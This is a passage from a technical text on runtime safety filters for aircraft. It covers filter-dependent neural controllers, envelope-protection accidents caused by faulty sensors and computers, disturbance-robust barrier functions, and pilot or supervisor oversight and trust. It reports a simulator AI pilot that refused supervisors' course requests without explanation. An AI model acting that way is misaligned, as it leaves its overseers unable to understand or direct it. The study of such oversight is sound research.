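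### Training with the filter on

Engineers can add a filter after training or train the network with the filter already in place. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues for the second approach. The network practises on the system it will control, so it can learn to work with the filter's corrections. It also avoids crashes during training and explores useful states instead of disastrous ones. After each practice run, the filter can help choose a safe starting point for the next.

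The danger is that the network learns to rely on the filter. Suppose the filter cuts every load-factor command above 4 g down to 4 g. Commands of 4, 6 and 9 g then produce the same flight and the same reward, so training gives the network no reason to prefer 4. If it settles on 9 and someone turns the filter off, the aircraft pulls 9 g. Designers can discourage this by subtracting a penalty for each correction, for example

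*r*′ = *r* − *c*‖*u* − *d*‖²,

where *r* is the original reward, *d* the network's command, *u* the filtered command and *c* the size of the penalty. With *c* at 0.1, a 9 g command now costs 2.5 points and a 4 g command costs nothing. Too large a penalty could make the network stay needlessly far from the limits.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) compared ways of training with a filter, averaging over repeated runs instead of picking the best one. It concluded that a network trained with a filter always risks becoming dependent on it. Filters that switch to a backup at the edge of a precomputed safe set were the easiest to learn with. Training with a filter helped *on-policy* algorithms, which learn only from the current network's behaviour, more than algorithms that also reuse old experience.

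More recent experiments show how heavily a network can depend on its filter. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained networks to control simulated systems while choosing how long to wait between commands. Longer waits are better because they require less communication. Without the filter and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on a quadrotor drone and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart balancing a pole. One measure of how far the system strayed from its target tripled on the drone and doubled on the cart. In another variant, on a pendulum with fixed waiting times, the filter intervened at 80.6% of steps, so it was doing most of the controlling and was largely responsible for the network's good safety record.

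Leaving the filter out of training also has drawbacks. In *FAITH* (2026), which trains a filter and a network together, a network that did not learn through the filter earned less reward because it had not adapted to the corrections. Safety also fell slightly, possibly because the network proposed more unsafe commands, which took up more of the stored examples used to train the filter. A new network trained through the finished filter did about as well as the original, with safety rates of 99.98% and 100% in two test environments. Because the filter was itself learned, these test results do not prove that it guarantees safety.

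For an aircraft, it seems best to train the network with the filter and a penalty, then measure how often the filter intervenes and how the network behaves in simulation without it. Have Leash would make the comparison in flight, using one network trained with the filter and another trained without it. Some dependence on the filter is tolerable in those flights because the selector gives control to the safety pilot if the filter's signal disappears. But the test crew can also turn the filter off by hand, and a network that depends on it should have control taken away at the same moment.

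## When the filter acts on wrong data or a wrong model

A filter that can overrule a pilot can also put a healthy aircraft into a dive. It computes *u* = *F*(*x*, *d*), so it depends on the sensors that measure the state *x*, the computer that evaluates *F* and the aircraft model used to design *F*. An error in any of these can make the filter override a safe command or pass a dangerous one.

### Qantas flight 72

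On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet in clear, smooth air. Three air data units sent airspeed, angle of attack and other values to its flight control computers. One unit began sending brief false values, or *spikes*, among the correct ones. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the captain flew by hand while false stall and overspeed warnings sounded. Two minutes after the first spikes, the aircraft's nose suddenly dropped.

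The ATSB, Australia's accident investigation agency, traced the dive to the way the computers combined three angle-of-attack readings. For most quantities they used the middle value, which a single bad unit cannot distort much. Angle of attack was an exception because one sensor is on the left of the fuselage and the other two are close together on the right. In a sideslip, the two on the right could share the same error and outvote a correct reading from the left. The computers therefore used the average of readings 1 and 2, with these safeguards:

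1. If reading 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value of all three, the computers ignored both and kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the difference lasted for more than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they went back to the current readings. They accepted the first new average without comparing the three readings and without the usual limit on how fast the average could change.

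These rules coped with steady errors, drifting values and single spikes. They failed if one spike ended within a second and another was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ran out. Airbus reproduced the dive in simulation with this sequence:

| Time since the first spike | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it | About 2.3° | About 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 to 1.2 s | A spike, then normal | About 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
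| 1.2 to 1.6 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| After 1.6 s | Normal | About 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

The limit on the rate of change normally suppresses spikes, but at the end it prolonged the error by slowing the return to the true value.

An airliner at a 26-degree angle of attack would be deeply stalled. The angle-of-attack protection commanded 4 degrees of nose-down elevator, and a separate function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed added 6 degrees. The captain pulled back at once, but his stick had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The nose reached 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 690 feet before he could bring it back up.

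The load factor fell to −0.8 g near the centre of the aircraft and probably below −1.2 g at the rear, so people not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The load at the centre stayed within the A330's limit of −1 g, but that limit is meant to protect the structure, not the people in the cabin. Less than three minutes later, more spikes caused a second, milder dive. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

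Using the middle value would have prevented this accident, because the other two units were working normally, but it would have left the aircraft exposed to the sideslip problem. A larger error would have done less harm, because the computers drop to alternate law when the average exceeds 30 degrees, and this switches off the angle-of-attack protection. A spike of 58 degrees instead of 50.6 would have raised the average above 30, leaving only the 6 degrees of elevator from the other function.

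Airbus had introduced the flaw in 1991 or 1992 while fixing another problem found in the same algorithm during flight tests. Its safety assessment considered a false high angle of attack that led to a pitch-down, but missed the sequence that could produce one. The ATSB concluded that engineers could probably have found it by systematically trying every type of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially at the transitions between modes. Testing only with known sensor faults would not have helped, because nobody had seen this type of fault.

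The investigators never established what triggered the fault. The unit's processor had probably labelled the value of one quantity as another, so other systems received the numbers as valid data. The ATSB reported three known cases in over 128 million hours of operation, only one of which led to a dive. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm.

The additional checks mentioned by the ATSB include comparing angle of attack with pitch. With wings level and no vertical wind, the angle of attack is the pitch angle minus the angle of climb, so an aircraft flying level with its nose 2 degrees up cannot have an angle of attack of 26 degrees. Because this check uses different sensors, it can expose an error that comparing three similar readings would miss.

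### Two frozen sensors

Six years later, a Lufthansa A321 dived because its flight control system used matching readings from two faulty sensors and rejected the correct reading from a third. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, the aircraft was climbing out of Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at about 19,500 feet. From then on, they reported about 4.5 degrees, whatever the aircraft did.

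This value was plausible, so at first nothing happened. But the angle that activates the protection falls as the Mach number rises. Shortly before the aircraft reached 31,000 feet, at Mach 0.675, that threshold had fallen to 4.2 degrees. The co-pilot noticed something odd in the speed display and disconnected the autopilot. The protection immediately activated and lowered the nose.

Normally, lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack and ends the intervention, but here the measured angle could not fall. The dive also increased the Mach number, which lowered the threshold further and led to another nose-down command.

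Pulling back might not help either. To stop the nose-down order, the pilot has to demand the frozen 4.5 degrees. On the stick scale described earlier, which runs from α<sub>prot</sub> to α<sub>max</sub>, that takes a stick position of

*s* = (4.5° − α<sub>prot</sub>)/(α<sub>max</sub> − α<sub>prot</sub>).

At Mach 0.675, α<sub>max</sub> was 5.8 degrees, so *s* was only about 0.19. As the aircraft speeds up, both angles fall and *s* grows. Once α<sub>max</sub> is below 4.5 degrees, *s* exceeds 1 and even full back stick is not enough. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015), an order from the European aviation regulator, describes this worst case and warns that it could lead to loss of control.

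The co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The commander took over, pulled fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet. The computers had rejected the third sensor, the only one that worked, because it disagreed with the other two.

For most of the next hour, the commander had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The crew found no procedure that fitted the problem. Technicians on the ground looked at sensor values the aircraft had sent automatically and worked out by text message what might have happened. Switching off air data unit 3 changed nothing. When the crew then switched off unit 2, the aircraft dropped to alternate law, which removed the protection, and the controls worked normally again. They landed safely, and nobody was hurt.

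Airbus turned this into an emergency procedure in which pilots switch off two of the three units to force the aircraft out of normal law. Pilots can therefore stop a false intervention only by giving up the real protection as well, and they have to diagnose the problem first. EASA's *AD 2012-0264-E* (2012) had already warned that sensors blocked at the same angle could cause a pitch-down that the crew might be unable to counteract.

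A sensor that freezes at a low angle can also hide a real stall. In November 2008, an A320 stalled and crashed near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the crew were doing low-speed checks and did not know that ice had blocked the angle-of-attack sensors.

Voting among three sensors works well if they fail independently. If each sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, the chance that two fail independently is about 3 in 100 million. If just 1% of failures also affect a second sensor, the chance of a double failure rises a hundredfold, to about 3 in a million. Ice, heavy rain or a shared manufacturing fault can make two sensors fail together.

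In 2015, EASA ordered airlines to replace the captain's and first officer's sensors with a model that worked better in harsh weather, but let them keep an older one in the standby position. Sensors of different designs are less likely to freeze at the same time. But the two new sensors still share a design, so they could outvote the third in the same way.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

A false angle-of-attack reading also set off MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface that carries the elevator. It was not a safety filter, because it added its own command and left the pilot's elevator command unchanged.

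Boeing designed MCAS to give the controls the right feel at high angles of attack, not to keep the aircraft inside a defined set of safe states. MCAS did not test whether the pilot's command was safe, so it was not guaranteed to let safe commands through.

The original version of MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could act repeatedly. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a false reading made it keep trimming the nose down. The elevator still followed the pilots' commands, but the stabiliser eventually overpowered it. The two crashes killed 346 people. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel or disable electric trim with the cut-out switches, but they first had to recognise what was happening.

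Boeing's revised MCAS for the 737 MAX compares readings from two angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counteract with the control column. Comparing sensors makes sense for any filter, but the limit on strength would not suit a filter that has to stop a faulty program, because the program could then override the filter.

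### A computing fault on a JetBlue A320

Correct measurements don't help if the computer corrupts the result. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the US board's records, the aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

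The autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive after four or five seconds, according to a preliminary notice from the French investigation agency BEA, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The notice adds that the dive probably happened as one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) took over from the other. The A320 has two of these computers, which help control the elevators and ailerons. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes an airline report that identifies the second computer as the cause.

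On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The same day, EASA issued an emergency order requiring airlines to replace or modify every ELAC with the affected version, L104, and return to the earlier L103+ before each aircraft's next passenger flight. The title of Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* indicates the scale.

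EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order in July 2026. It calls the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. It warns that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could load the aircraft beyond its structural strength.

A high-energy particle passing through a chip can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, which engineers call a *single-event upset*. In an eight-digit binary number, flipping the last digit changes 2 to 3, and flipping the first changes it to 130. Dewi Daniels, writing for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, reports that Airbus found a recent ELAC software release susceptible to such upsets.

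It is unsettled whether a bit flipped on the JetBlue flight, and the space physicist Matthew Owens told Astronomy that nobody yet knew if that was the cause. Asianet Newsable quotes Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, as saying that solar radiation that day was normal and far too weak to affect the aircraft. He suspects a cosmic ray from outside the solar system. The remedy, going back to L103+, suggests that the software matters more than the source of the particle. The same radiation reaches aircraft with either version, so the change makes sense only if L103+ handles corrupted data better.

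This dive matters for filters even though no public account suggests that envelope protection commanded it. A computer can corrupt the elevator order after the filter has checked the command, when the filter can no longer stop it. If the protection runs on the faulty computer, the fault may disable the protection too.

Another computer or channel therefore has to catch such errors. The ATSB explains that each main flight control computer in the A330 has a command channel and a monitoring channel, which both calculate the correct elevator position. If the elevator's actual position differs from the monitoring channel's result for too long, another computer takes over. The short delay avoids false alarms, but it also lets a wrong command move the elevator until the other computer takes over.

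On the Qantas flight, this comparison transferred elevator control to a second computer about two seconds after the dive began, but only because the two channels had sampled the spikes at slightly different moments. The comparison could not have prevented the dive, because it can detect a fault in one channel, such as a flipped bit, but not a flaw in the algorithm both channels used.

### Wind, damage and delay

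A filter can also fail with perfect data and a working computer if the aircraft does not behave like the model. For example, Singletary and colleagues used a model without wind, so their method could classify a state as safe even if wind would carry the real aircraft across the boundary during the backup turn.

An aircraft flying at 200 m/s towards an airspace boundary in still air needs about 2.35 km to stop closing on it with a level turn at 60 degrees of bank. A wind blowing towards the boundary carries the aircraft further while it turns, and the aircraft has to turn past parallel to the boundary before it stops drifting outwards. The table shows the extra distance, and how much of a 10 km square of airspace the aircraft loses if the filter keeps that margin on all four sides.

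| Wind towards the boundary | Extra distance needed | Airspace lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 190 m | 7% |
| 20 m/s | 380 m | 15% |
| 30 m/s | 580 m | 22% |

An aircraft can estimate the wind by comparing its velocity through the air with its GPS velocity over the ground. If the filter includes the estimate in its simulation, the margin has to cover only gusts and errors in the estimate, which leaves much more room to fly.

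Delay between measurement and response also reduces the room left to maneuver, as it does before a pull-up. If the delay is constant and known, the filter can start its simulation from where the aircraft will be when the command takes effect. If the delay varies, the designer has to assume the longest delay.

Damage can be harder to allow for, because the aircraft may no longer be able to hold the safe condition that the backup was supposed to reach. A level turn at 60 degrees of bank needs 2 g. If the damaged aircraft can pull only 1.8 g, its vertical lift is 0.9 times its weight, and it begins to sink. After ten seconds it has lost about 50 m and is descending at about 10 m/s. Raising the altitude floor only delays the violation, because the turn is no longer forward invariant.

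A gentler backup, such as a level turn at 45 degrees, would tolerate more damage. But the turn is wider, so the pilot would lose another 1.7 km of straight flight towards every boundary, even in an undamaged aircraft. A filter could avoid this loss by switching to the gentler turn only after it detects damage, but its safety would then depend on detecting the damage in time.

### Building the disturbance into the condition

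For a control barrier function, designers can calculate the effect of a disturbance directly. Suppose that the filter enforces *ḣ* ≥ −α*h* in its model, but a disturbance can make the real margin fall faster by up to δ. The real aircraft then satisfies only

*ḣ* ≥ −α*h* − δ.

The right-hand side reaches zero when *h* is −δ/α, so the margin can fall below zero but not below −δ/α. In the earlier example of a pilot who commands the descent rate directly, with α at 0.1 per second, a steady downdraught of 5 m/s could push the aircraft up to 50 m below its floor.

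A *robust* barrier function allows for the disturbance in advance. The filter requires the predicted rate to satisfy

*ḣ* ≥ −α*h* + δ.

In the full downdraught, the aircraft now approaches the floor without crossing it. In still air, it levels off 50 m above the floor, so the pilot loses the use of that height. Raising α to 0.5 reduces the loss to 10 m, but the filter then intervenes later and needs a harder recovery. The stricter condition also requires a 5 m/s climb at the floor, and if the aircraft cannot climb that fast, no control input satisfies the condition.

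The guarantee also holds only if the disturbance stays within the assumed bound δ. If the designer assumes downdraughts of at most 5 m/s and the aircraft meets one of 8 m/s, it can still sink 30 m below the floor. A bound large enough to cover the worst storm would make the filter intrusive in ordinary weather.

### Simple models with a bound on the error

Filters that simulate a backup usually use a simplified, or *reduced-order*, model because a full model of an aircraft takes too long to run. Designers can still guarantee safety if they prove a *tracking bound*, a maximum distance between the simulated path and the real one. The filter then accepts a simulated path only if it clears every limit by at least that distance. With a bound of 100 m, for example, simulated paths must stay within the middle 800 m of a corridor 1 km wide.

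The size of the bound depends on the length of the simulation and on the backup controller. Suppose the model's velocity is wrong by at most *q*, and that a difference between the two paths tends to grow at a rate *k*. After *T* seconds, the error is at most

(*q*/*k*)(e<sup>*kT*</sup> − 1).

With *q* at 1 m/s and *k* at 0.1 per second, the error is 5 m after a four-second pull-up but about 390 m after a 37-second turn. If the backup steers the aircraft back towards the predicted path, so that deviations shrink at rate *k*, the error never exceeds *q*/*k*, or 10 m. A backup that corrects its errors can therefore save far more airspace than a more detailed model.

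Such a bound is hard to prove for a real aircraft. Engineers can measure tracking errors in flight tests, but larger errors than the ones they observe may be possible. Even with the controls working normally, the VISTA's load factor slightly exceeded limits that it had stayed within in the model. A bound measured on an undamaged aircraft may also be useless after a bird strike or with ice on the wings.

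The filter can check the bound in flight by comparing the state it predicted a moment ago with the state it measures now. If the difference exceeds the bound, the proof no longer applies, although the cause could equally be a bad sensor. If a pilot is on board, the filter can warn them and hand over control, as an Airbus does when it drops out of normal law. An uncrewed aircraft has nobody to take over, so it needs a fallback that relies on fewer sensors and gentler manoeuvres than the filter does.

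## Authority, awareness and trust: what filters do to human oversight

Designers must decide in advance whose command prevails when a filter and a pilot disagree. The filter may override the pilot, the pilot may be able to override the filter, or a monitor may disconnect an autopilot and return control to the pilot. One aircraft can combine these arrangements. The F-16's Auto GCAS overrides the pilot, but pilots can switch it off during operations (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*).

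### Who has the last word

The case for letting the filter override the pilot is strongest when the pilot cannot respond, like the student over Arizona. A pilot with *spatial disorientation*, a false sense of the aircraft's attitude or motion, may be no better able to recover the aircraft. Lyons and colleagues note that such a pilot may not recognise a warning or may fly the wrong escape manoeuvre. Letting the pilot override the filter would not help either, because a pilot who feels that the aircraft is climbing has reason to resist a pull-up.

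The case against filters that pilots cannot override is that a filter can be faulty. On Qantas flight 72, the captain was alert and pulled his stick the right way, but at first it had no effect. A pilot who cannot override the filter also remains responsible for a flight without fully controlling it.

A pilot with an override can act on information that the filter lacks. Crossing an airspace boundary may be the safest way around a thunderstorm, but a filter with no information about the storm will enforce the boundary. However, an override also allows a confused pilot, or an object jammed against the stick, to defeat a filter that is working correctly.

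If an AI issues the commands, the filter can override the AI and a person can override both, as the safety pilot can on the VISTA. It is harder to decide whether the filter or the person should have final authority.

### The override dilemma

An override that can stop a faulty filter also lets a disoriented pilot defeat a sound one. Which effect matters more depends on how often each situation occurs. Let *N*<sub>f</sub> be the number of faulty interventions and *N*<sub>s</sub> the number that the aircraft needs to survive. Let *p*<sub>f</sub> and *p*<sub>s</sub> be the shares of each that pilots override. If every uncorrected fault and every defeated rescue costs one aircraft, then

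aircraft saved by the override = *N*<sub>f</sub>*p*<sub>f</sub> − *N*<sub>s</sub>*p*<sub>s</sub>.

Suppose one intervention in 100 is faulty, and pilots override 90% of the faulty ones and 5% of the needed ones. For every 100 interventions, the override saves 0.9 aircraft and loses about five. Pilots would have to override fewer than 1% of the needed interventions to break even. They are unlikely to be that accurate, because a filter mostly intervenes when the pilot has misjudged the situation. But if half of all interventions were faulty, the same pilots would save 45 aircraft and lose 2.5. An override therefore makes most sense for a filter that has unreliable data or that pilots rarely need.

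A switch's usefulness also depends on how much time the pilots have. No pilot could have found one in the first two seconds of the Qantas dive, but the Lufthansa crew near Bilbao had most of an hour to deal with their frozen sensors. A dive towards the ground usually lasts only seconds. A switch that takes several seconds of deliberate effort would therefore help against a lasting fault, and a disoriented pilot could hardly use it by reflex. It would not help if the filter failed close to the ground, so designers still have to prevent sudden faults by checking the data.

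The F-16 has a pilot-activated recovery system (PARS) for disoriented pilots who know that something is wrong. Jedick's *Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* describes a demonstration in which the aircraft rolled upside down at about 20,000 feet and entered a 30-degree dive. The pilot pressed a button, and the computer immediately took command. PARS avoids the dilemma because the pilot asks for the intervention, but it cannot help a pilot who doesn't realize anything is wrong.

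In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, 13 pilots gave widely differing opinions of active cockpit countermeasures. Those with experience of private flying expected private pilots to be more receptive. One explained that a light aircraft has no ejection seat ("two yellow handles to pull").

### Handing control back

*Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems* (Hook, Clark and colleagues, 2016) proposes the hand-back arrangement for small private aircraft. The team came from the University of Tulsa, NASA, the FAA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Loss of control causes more than 40% of fatal accidents in these aircraft, and even a device that only keeps the wings level could prevent many of them. But a basic autopilot cost $20,000 to $25,000 to install in a Cessna 182, and some aircraft are worth less than that.

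Their solution is to put a cheap autopilot, developed to a lower standard, behind a trusted monitor. The monitor watches the autopilot's inputs and commands, and disconnects it if the aircraft is heading for an unsafe state. The human pilot then serves as the backup controller, with training and a licence as the evidence that the backup works. The safety argument makes four main demands:

- Only the pilot can engage the autopilot, and the pilot can disengage it at any time.
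- Nobody can engage it while the aircraft is in an unsafe state.
- The monitor disconnects it if the aircraft enters an unsafe state for any reason.
- The monitor disconnects it early enough for the pilot to prevent a loss of control.

The best argument for this design is that many of these aircraft would otherwise have no autopilot. Hook and colleagues cite an estimate by a joint committee on general aviation safety that fitting autopilots to more than 100,000 aircraft would halve loss-of-control accidents at night and in cloud. An autopilot that occasionally hands back control at a bad moment could be safer than flying by hand for hours.

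The last demand is hard to meet because people take time to respond. In December 2014, a fault in an AirAsia A320's rudder limiter and the crew's response to it put the aircraft into alternate law and disconnected the autopilot. *Flying by Feeling* (Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021) reports that nine seconds passed before a pilot made a correcting input, by which time the aircraft had banked to 54 degrees. The crew then stalled it, and all 162 people on board died.

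The monitor has to allow for such a delay. A light aircraft diving at 20 degrees and 60 m/s loses about 22 m in a 2 g pull-up, and a nine-second delay adds 185 m. An automatic recovery could start at 22 m plus a safety margin, but a monitor that relies on the pilot would have to act above 200 m. It would disconnect the autopilot in many situations that the autopilot could have handled.

The pilot may also be disoriented or distracted, two of the conditions that make an autopilot valuable. For cases the pilot cannot handle, Hook and colleagues suggest another means of recovery, such as a whole-aircraft parachute. The ban on engaging the autopilot in an unsafe state would also stop a pilot who has lost control in cloud from using it to level the wings, whereas an F-16 pilot can use PARS in much the same situation. The ban makes sense for an autopilot that nobody has tested in unusual attitudes,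 but it rules out this kind of recovery, which is one of the best uses of a good autopilot.

The team first tried the idea on a small drone whose autopilot received deliberately unreliable position data. The monitor compared successive positions and gave control to a human pilot when they were too far apart. This happened several times in each flight, and the handovers became so routine that at times it was unclear who was flying. After experiments with delayed alerts, the team concluded that pilots need prompt, aggressive signals when they receive control.

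### Not knowing who is flying

The same confusion arose in the Auto GCAS flight tests. According to Hook and colleagues, test pilots thought they had flown a recovery themselves, and learned only from later analysis that the system had started it slightly earlier. The pilots were experts and were expecting the manoeuvre. A pilot's account of who saved the aircraft is therefore weak evidence, whether or not the pilot credits the system.

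A filter that changes a command gradually is harder to notice than an abrupt 5 g pull-up. Van Baelen and colleagues write that envelope protection that mixes its own inputs with the pilot's does so "under the hood". The stick does not move or stiffen, so the pilot may misjudge how the aircraft responds to it. With the blending filter from the F-16 tests, the same pull on the stick produces different load factors depending on how close the aircraft is to the limit.

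A pilot who does not know that a filter is acting may mistake its effect for a fault. If the aircraft responds weakly to a roll command near an airspace boundary, the pilot may suspect the ailerons and start switching systems off. A pilot may also assume that a protection still works after a failure has removed it. To avoid both mistakes, a pilot needs to know which limits the filter is enforcing and whether it is currently changing the pilot's command.

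### How fighter pilots came to trust Auto GCAS

Pilots may switch off a filter they distrust, or fly closer to danger if they trust it too much. Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base to learn what made them trust a filter. Avoiding false alarms mattered most, but the pilots also valued the system's reliability, the chevrons that showed when it was about to act, and a recovery similar to the one they would have flown. The sample is small, and operational pilots had not seen the system work as often as these test pilots had.

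A larger study followed operational F-16 pilots from 2015 to 2018. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises its three years:

| Year | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Had experienced an activation | Level of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | About 10% | Highly variable, moderate at best |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | About 20% | Moderate to high |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | About 34% | Very high throughout |

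In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors added to their uncertainty. Some units flew with it switched off, and others turned it off for formation flying. In the second year, the video of the Arizona rescue was a turning point. Instructors also had pilots practise with PARS, which made the automatic recovery more familiar. By the third year, the system was part of the pilots' training, and engineers were preparing a fix for a new kind of nuisance activation.

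The study shows that pilots can come to accept a filter that overrides them, but it cannot separate the effect of the rescues from those of better training and growing familiarity. The number of survey responses also fell by almost half, and Lyons does not say whether the same pilots took part each year. A separate analysis, *Examination of factors related to pilot acceptance behaviors* (2019), used a survey of 142 F-16 pilots and found that how useful they considered the system was strongly related to how they used it. This is consistent with the rescues being important, though a survey cannot prove that pilots' views of the system's usefulness caused them to use it as they did.

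Pilots can trust Auto GCAS too much. It does not act in every dangerous dive, so they should not count on it. Lyons and colleagues warned early on that pilots might use it as a combat tool and treat the chevrons as a guide to how low they could safely go. By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing, an attack on ground targets with the aircraft's gun. They may have recovered earlier when the chevrons appeared, or they may have pressed their attacks further. A survey of trust cannot show which, but comparing recovery heights before and after the system arrived would help.

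### A crew with an AI pilot

*Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, describes a 2024 simulator study at Georgia Tech in which people supervised an AI pilot. The analysis covered 27 participants, 22 of whom had no flying experience. Each sat in a mock aircraft cabin and classified ships off a coast while the AI flew. Armed ships damaged the aircraft if it came within range.

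Each participant completed eight runs, one for every combination of four AI behaviours and two workloads, which gave 216 runs in all. The light workload had 10 ships moving at 5 knots, and the heavy one had 20 ships moving at 15 knots. The AI behaved as follows:

- **Waypoint:** it flew a set search pattern, and the participant had to steer it away from armed ships.
- **Collaborative:** it could refuse the participant's requests for a new course.
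- **Collision avoidance:** a control barrier function filter steered the aircraft round the danger zones.
- **Search optimisation:** it could suggest a better search pattern, which the participant accepted or rejected.

A second paper, *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, compares the waypoint behaviour with collision avoidance. Under the heavy workload, the filter reduced damage and made results more consistent, but missions took longer. After each run, participants answered one question to test their awareness. Under the heavy workload, 19 people (70.3%) passed without the filter and 12 (44.4%) passed with it. Under the light workload, the filter made no difference.

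The drop in awareness is plausible but uncertain. The example question for one condition was how many red targets appeared, while the example for the other was which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships, which may be harder to answer. The questions also tested awareness of the ships and the aircraft's damage, but not of whether the filter was changing the course. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the control screen just as much with the filter as without it, so any drop in awareness was not reflected in how long they looked at the screen.

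The filter's failures give stronger evidence that participants relied on it. When many ships were close together, the optimisation sometimes had no solution, and the aircraft flew on into a danger zone with no warning from the system. Participants could steer away by hand, but those who did not took damage. The plot of damage under the heavy workload shows five outliers caused by such failures and omits five more extreme values. The typical run was safer with the filter, but a safety filter also has to prevent the rare bad runs. Participants said they trusted the AI less after a failure, which was reasonable but too late to prevent the damage.

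Participants were most frustrated when the AI refused requests without explaining why. Under the heavy workload, their awareness was best with search optimisation, where they had to judge the AI's suggestions. Making regular decisions may keep a supervisor engaged, but a filter that has half a second to prevent a crash cannot wait for approval. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) describes a similar division of attention among fighter pilots, who must monitor an automated pilot while they handle other combat tasks.

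The filter also left the main judgements to the people on board. It steered round danger zones but did not decide which ships mattered or whether avoiding damage was worth the extra time. The study combined damage *D* and mission time *T* into the score

1 − ½(*D*/*D*<sub>max</sub> + *T*/*T*<sub>max</sub>),

where the maximums are the largest values that any participant recorded. This gives damage and delay equal weight. A crew searching for survivors might accept more risk to save time, and a crew on a routine patrol might accept less. A filter that enforces only its written limits cannot make that choice for them.

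### Making the limits felt

Researchers at TU Delft have tried using the control stick to inform pilots about envelope protection. In an early trial, Ellerbroek, Rodriguez y Martin and colleagues (2015) found that people could tell when the protection was limiting them but could not consistently detect changes in the aircraft's condition.

*Evaluation of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection* (Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2019) then tested a fuller design with 11 professional Airbus pilots. The stick gave a short tick when the aircraft left the safe part of its envelope and stiffened as the aircraft approached the limit. It shook near a stall, and its neutral point moved when the pilot needed to correct. The pilots flew approaches through *windshear*, a sudden change in wind, and with ice building up on the wings. They clearly preferred the new stick, but it did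 not significantly improve their performance or safety margins.

The next two experiments tested vibration and force separately. In the vibration experiment, 24 pilots with private or light-aircraft licences flew four windshear recoveries with directional ticks and four without, and half started with the ticks. They lost an average of 286 m with the ticks and 294 m without, not a significant difference. Pilots who started with the ticks seemed to learn faster, but the statistics did not confirm this.

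In the force experiment, the stick stiffened and moved towards the correct position. Twelve pilots flew four recoveries with this guidance and then four without it. On the first recovery, they lost an average of 316 m, compared with 394 m for pilots with no feedback and 400 m for those who had felt ticks in the earlier experiment. Van Baelen and colleagues also measured how far, and for how long, the angle of attack exceeded its limit:

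excess = ∫ max{0, α − α<sub>limit</sub>} d*t*.

The excess was measured in degree-seconds, so exceeding the limit by 2 degrees for three seconds gives 6. On the first recovery, the excess was significantly lower with force guidance than with ticks, but the difference between force guidance and no feedback was not quite statistically significant. Performance got worse as soon as the guidance stopped.

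This dependence is a serious drawback because the guidance needs the same data as the envelope protection. If ice blocked the airspeed probes, as it did on Air France flight 447, a pilot could lose both the protection and an accurate sense of the limits at the same time. Van Baelen and colleagues recommend vibration for training and force guidance for everyday flying, provided it is always available. Regular practice without the guidance would be a sensible addition.

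Pilots in the earlier tests were sometimes unsure which limit had caused the force they felt. In *Supplementing Haptic Feedback in Flight Envelope Protection Through Visual Display Indications*, de Rooij, Van Baelen and colleagues (2023) added symbols to the main flight display that show the limit responsible and the strength and direction of the force. Sixteen professional Airbus pilots preferred this display and understood the stick's feedback better with it. They spent slightly less time outside the flight envelope, but the measurements showed no clear improvement overall.

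### Displays, logs and the off switch

These studies support showing pilots when the filter is about to intervene, as the chevrons do, and then which limit caused the intervention. For a blending filter, the display could also show the backup's share of the command. The evidence for such displays comes more from what pilots say than from how they fly, so designers should test them with unexpected faults instead of relying on preferences.

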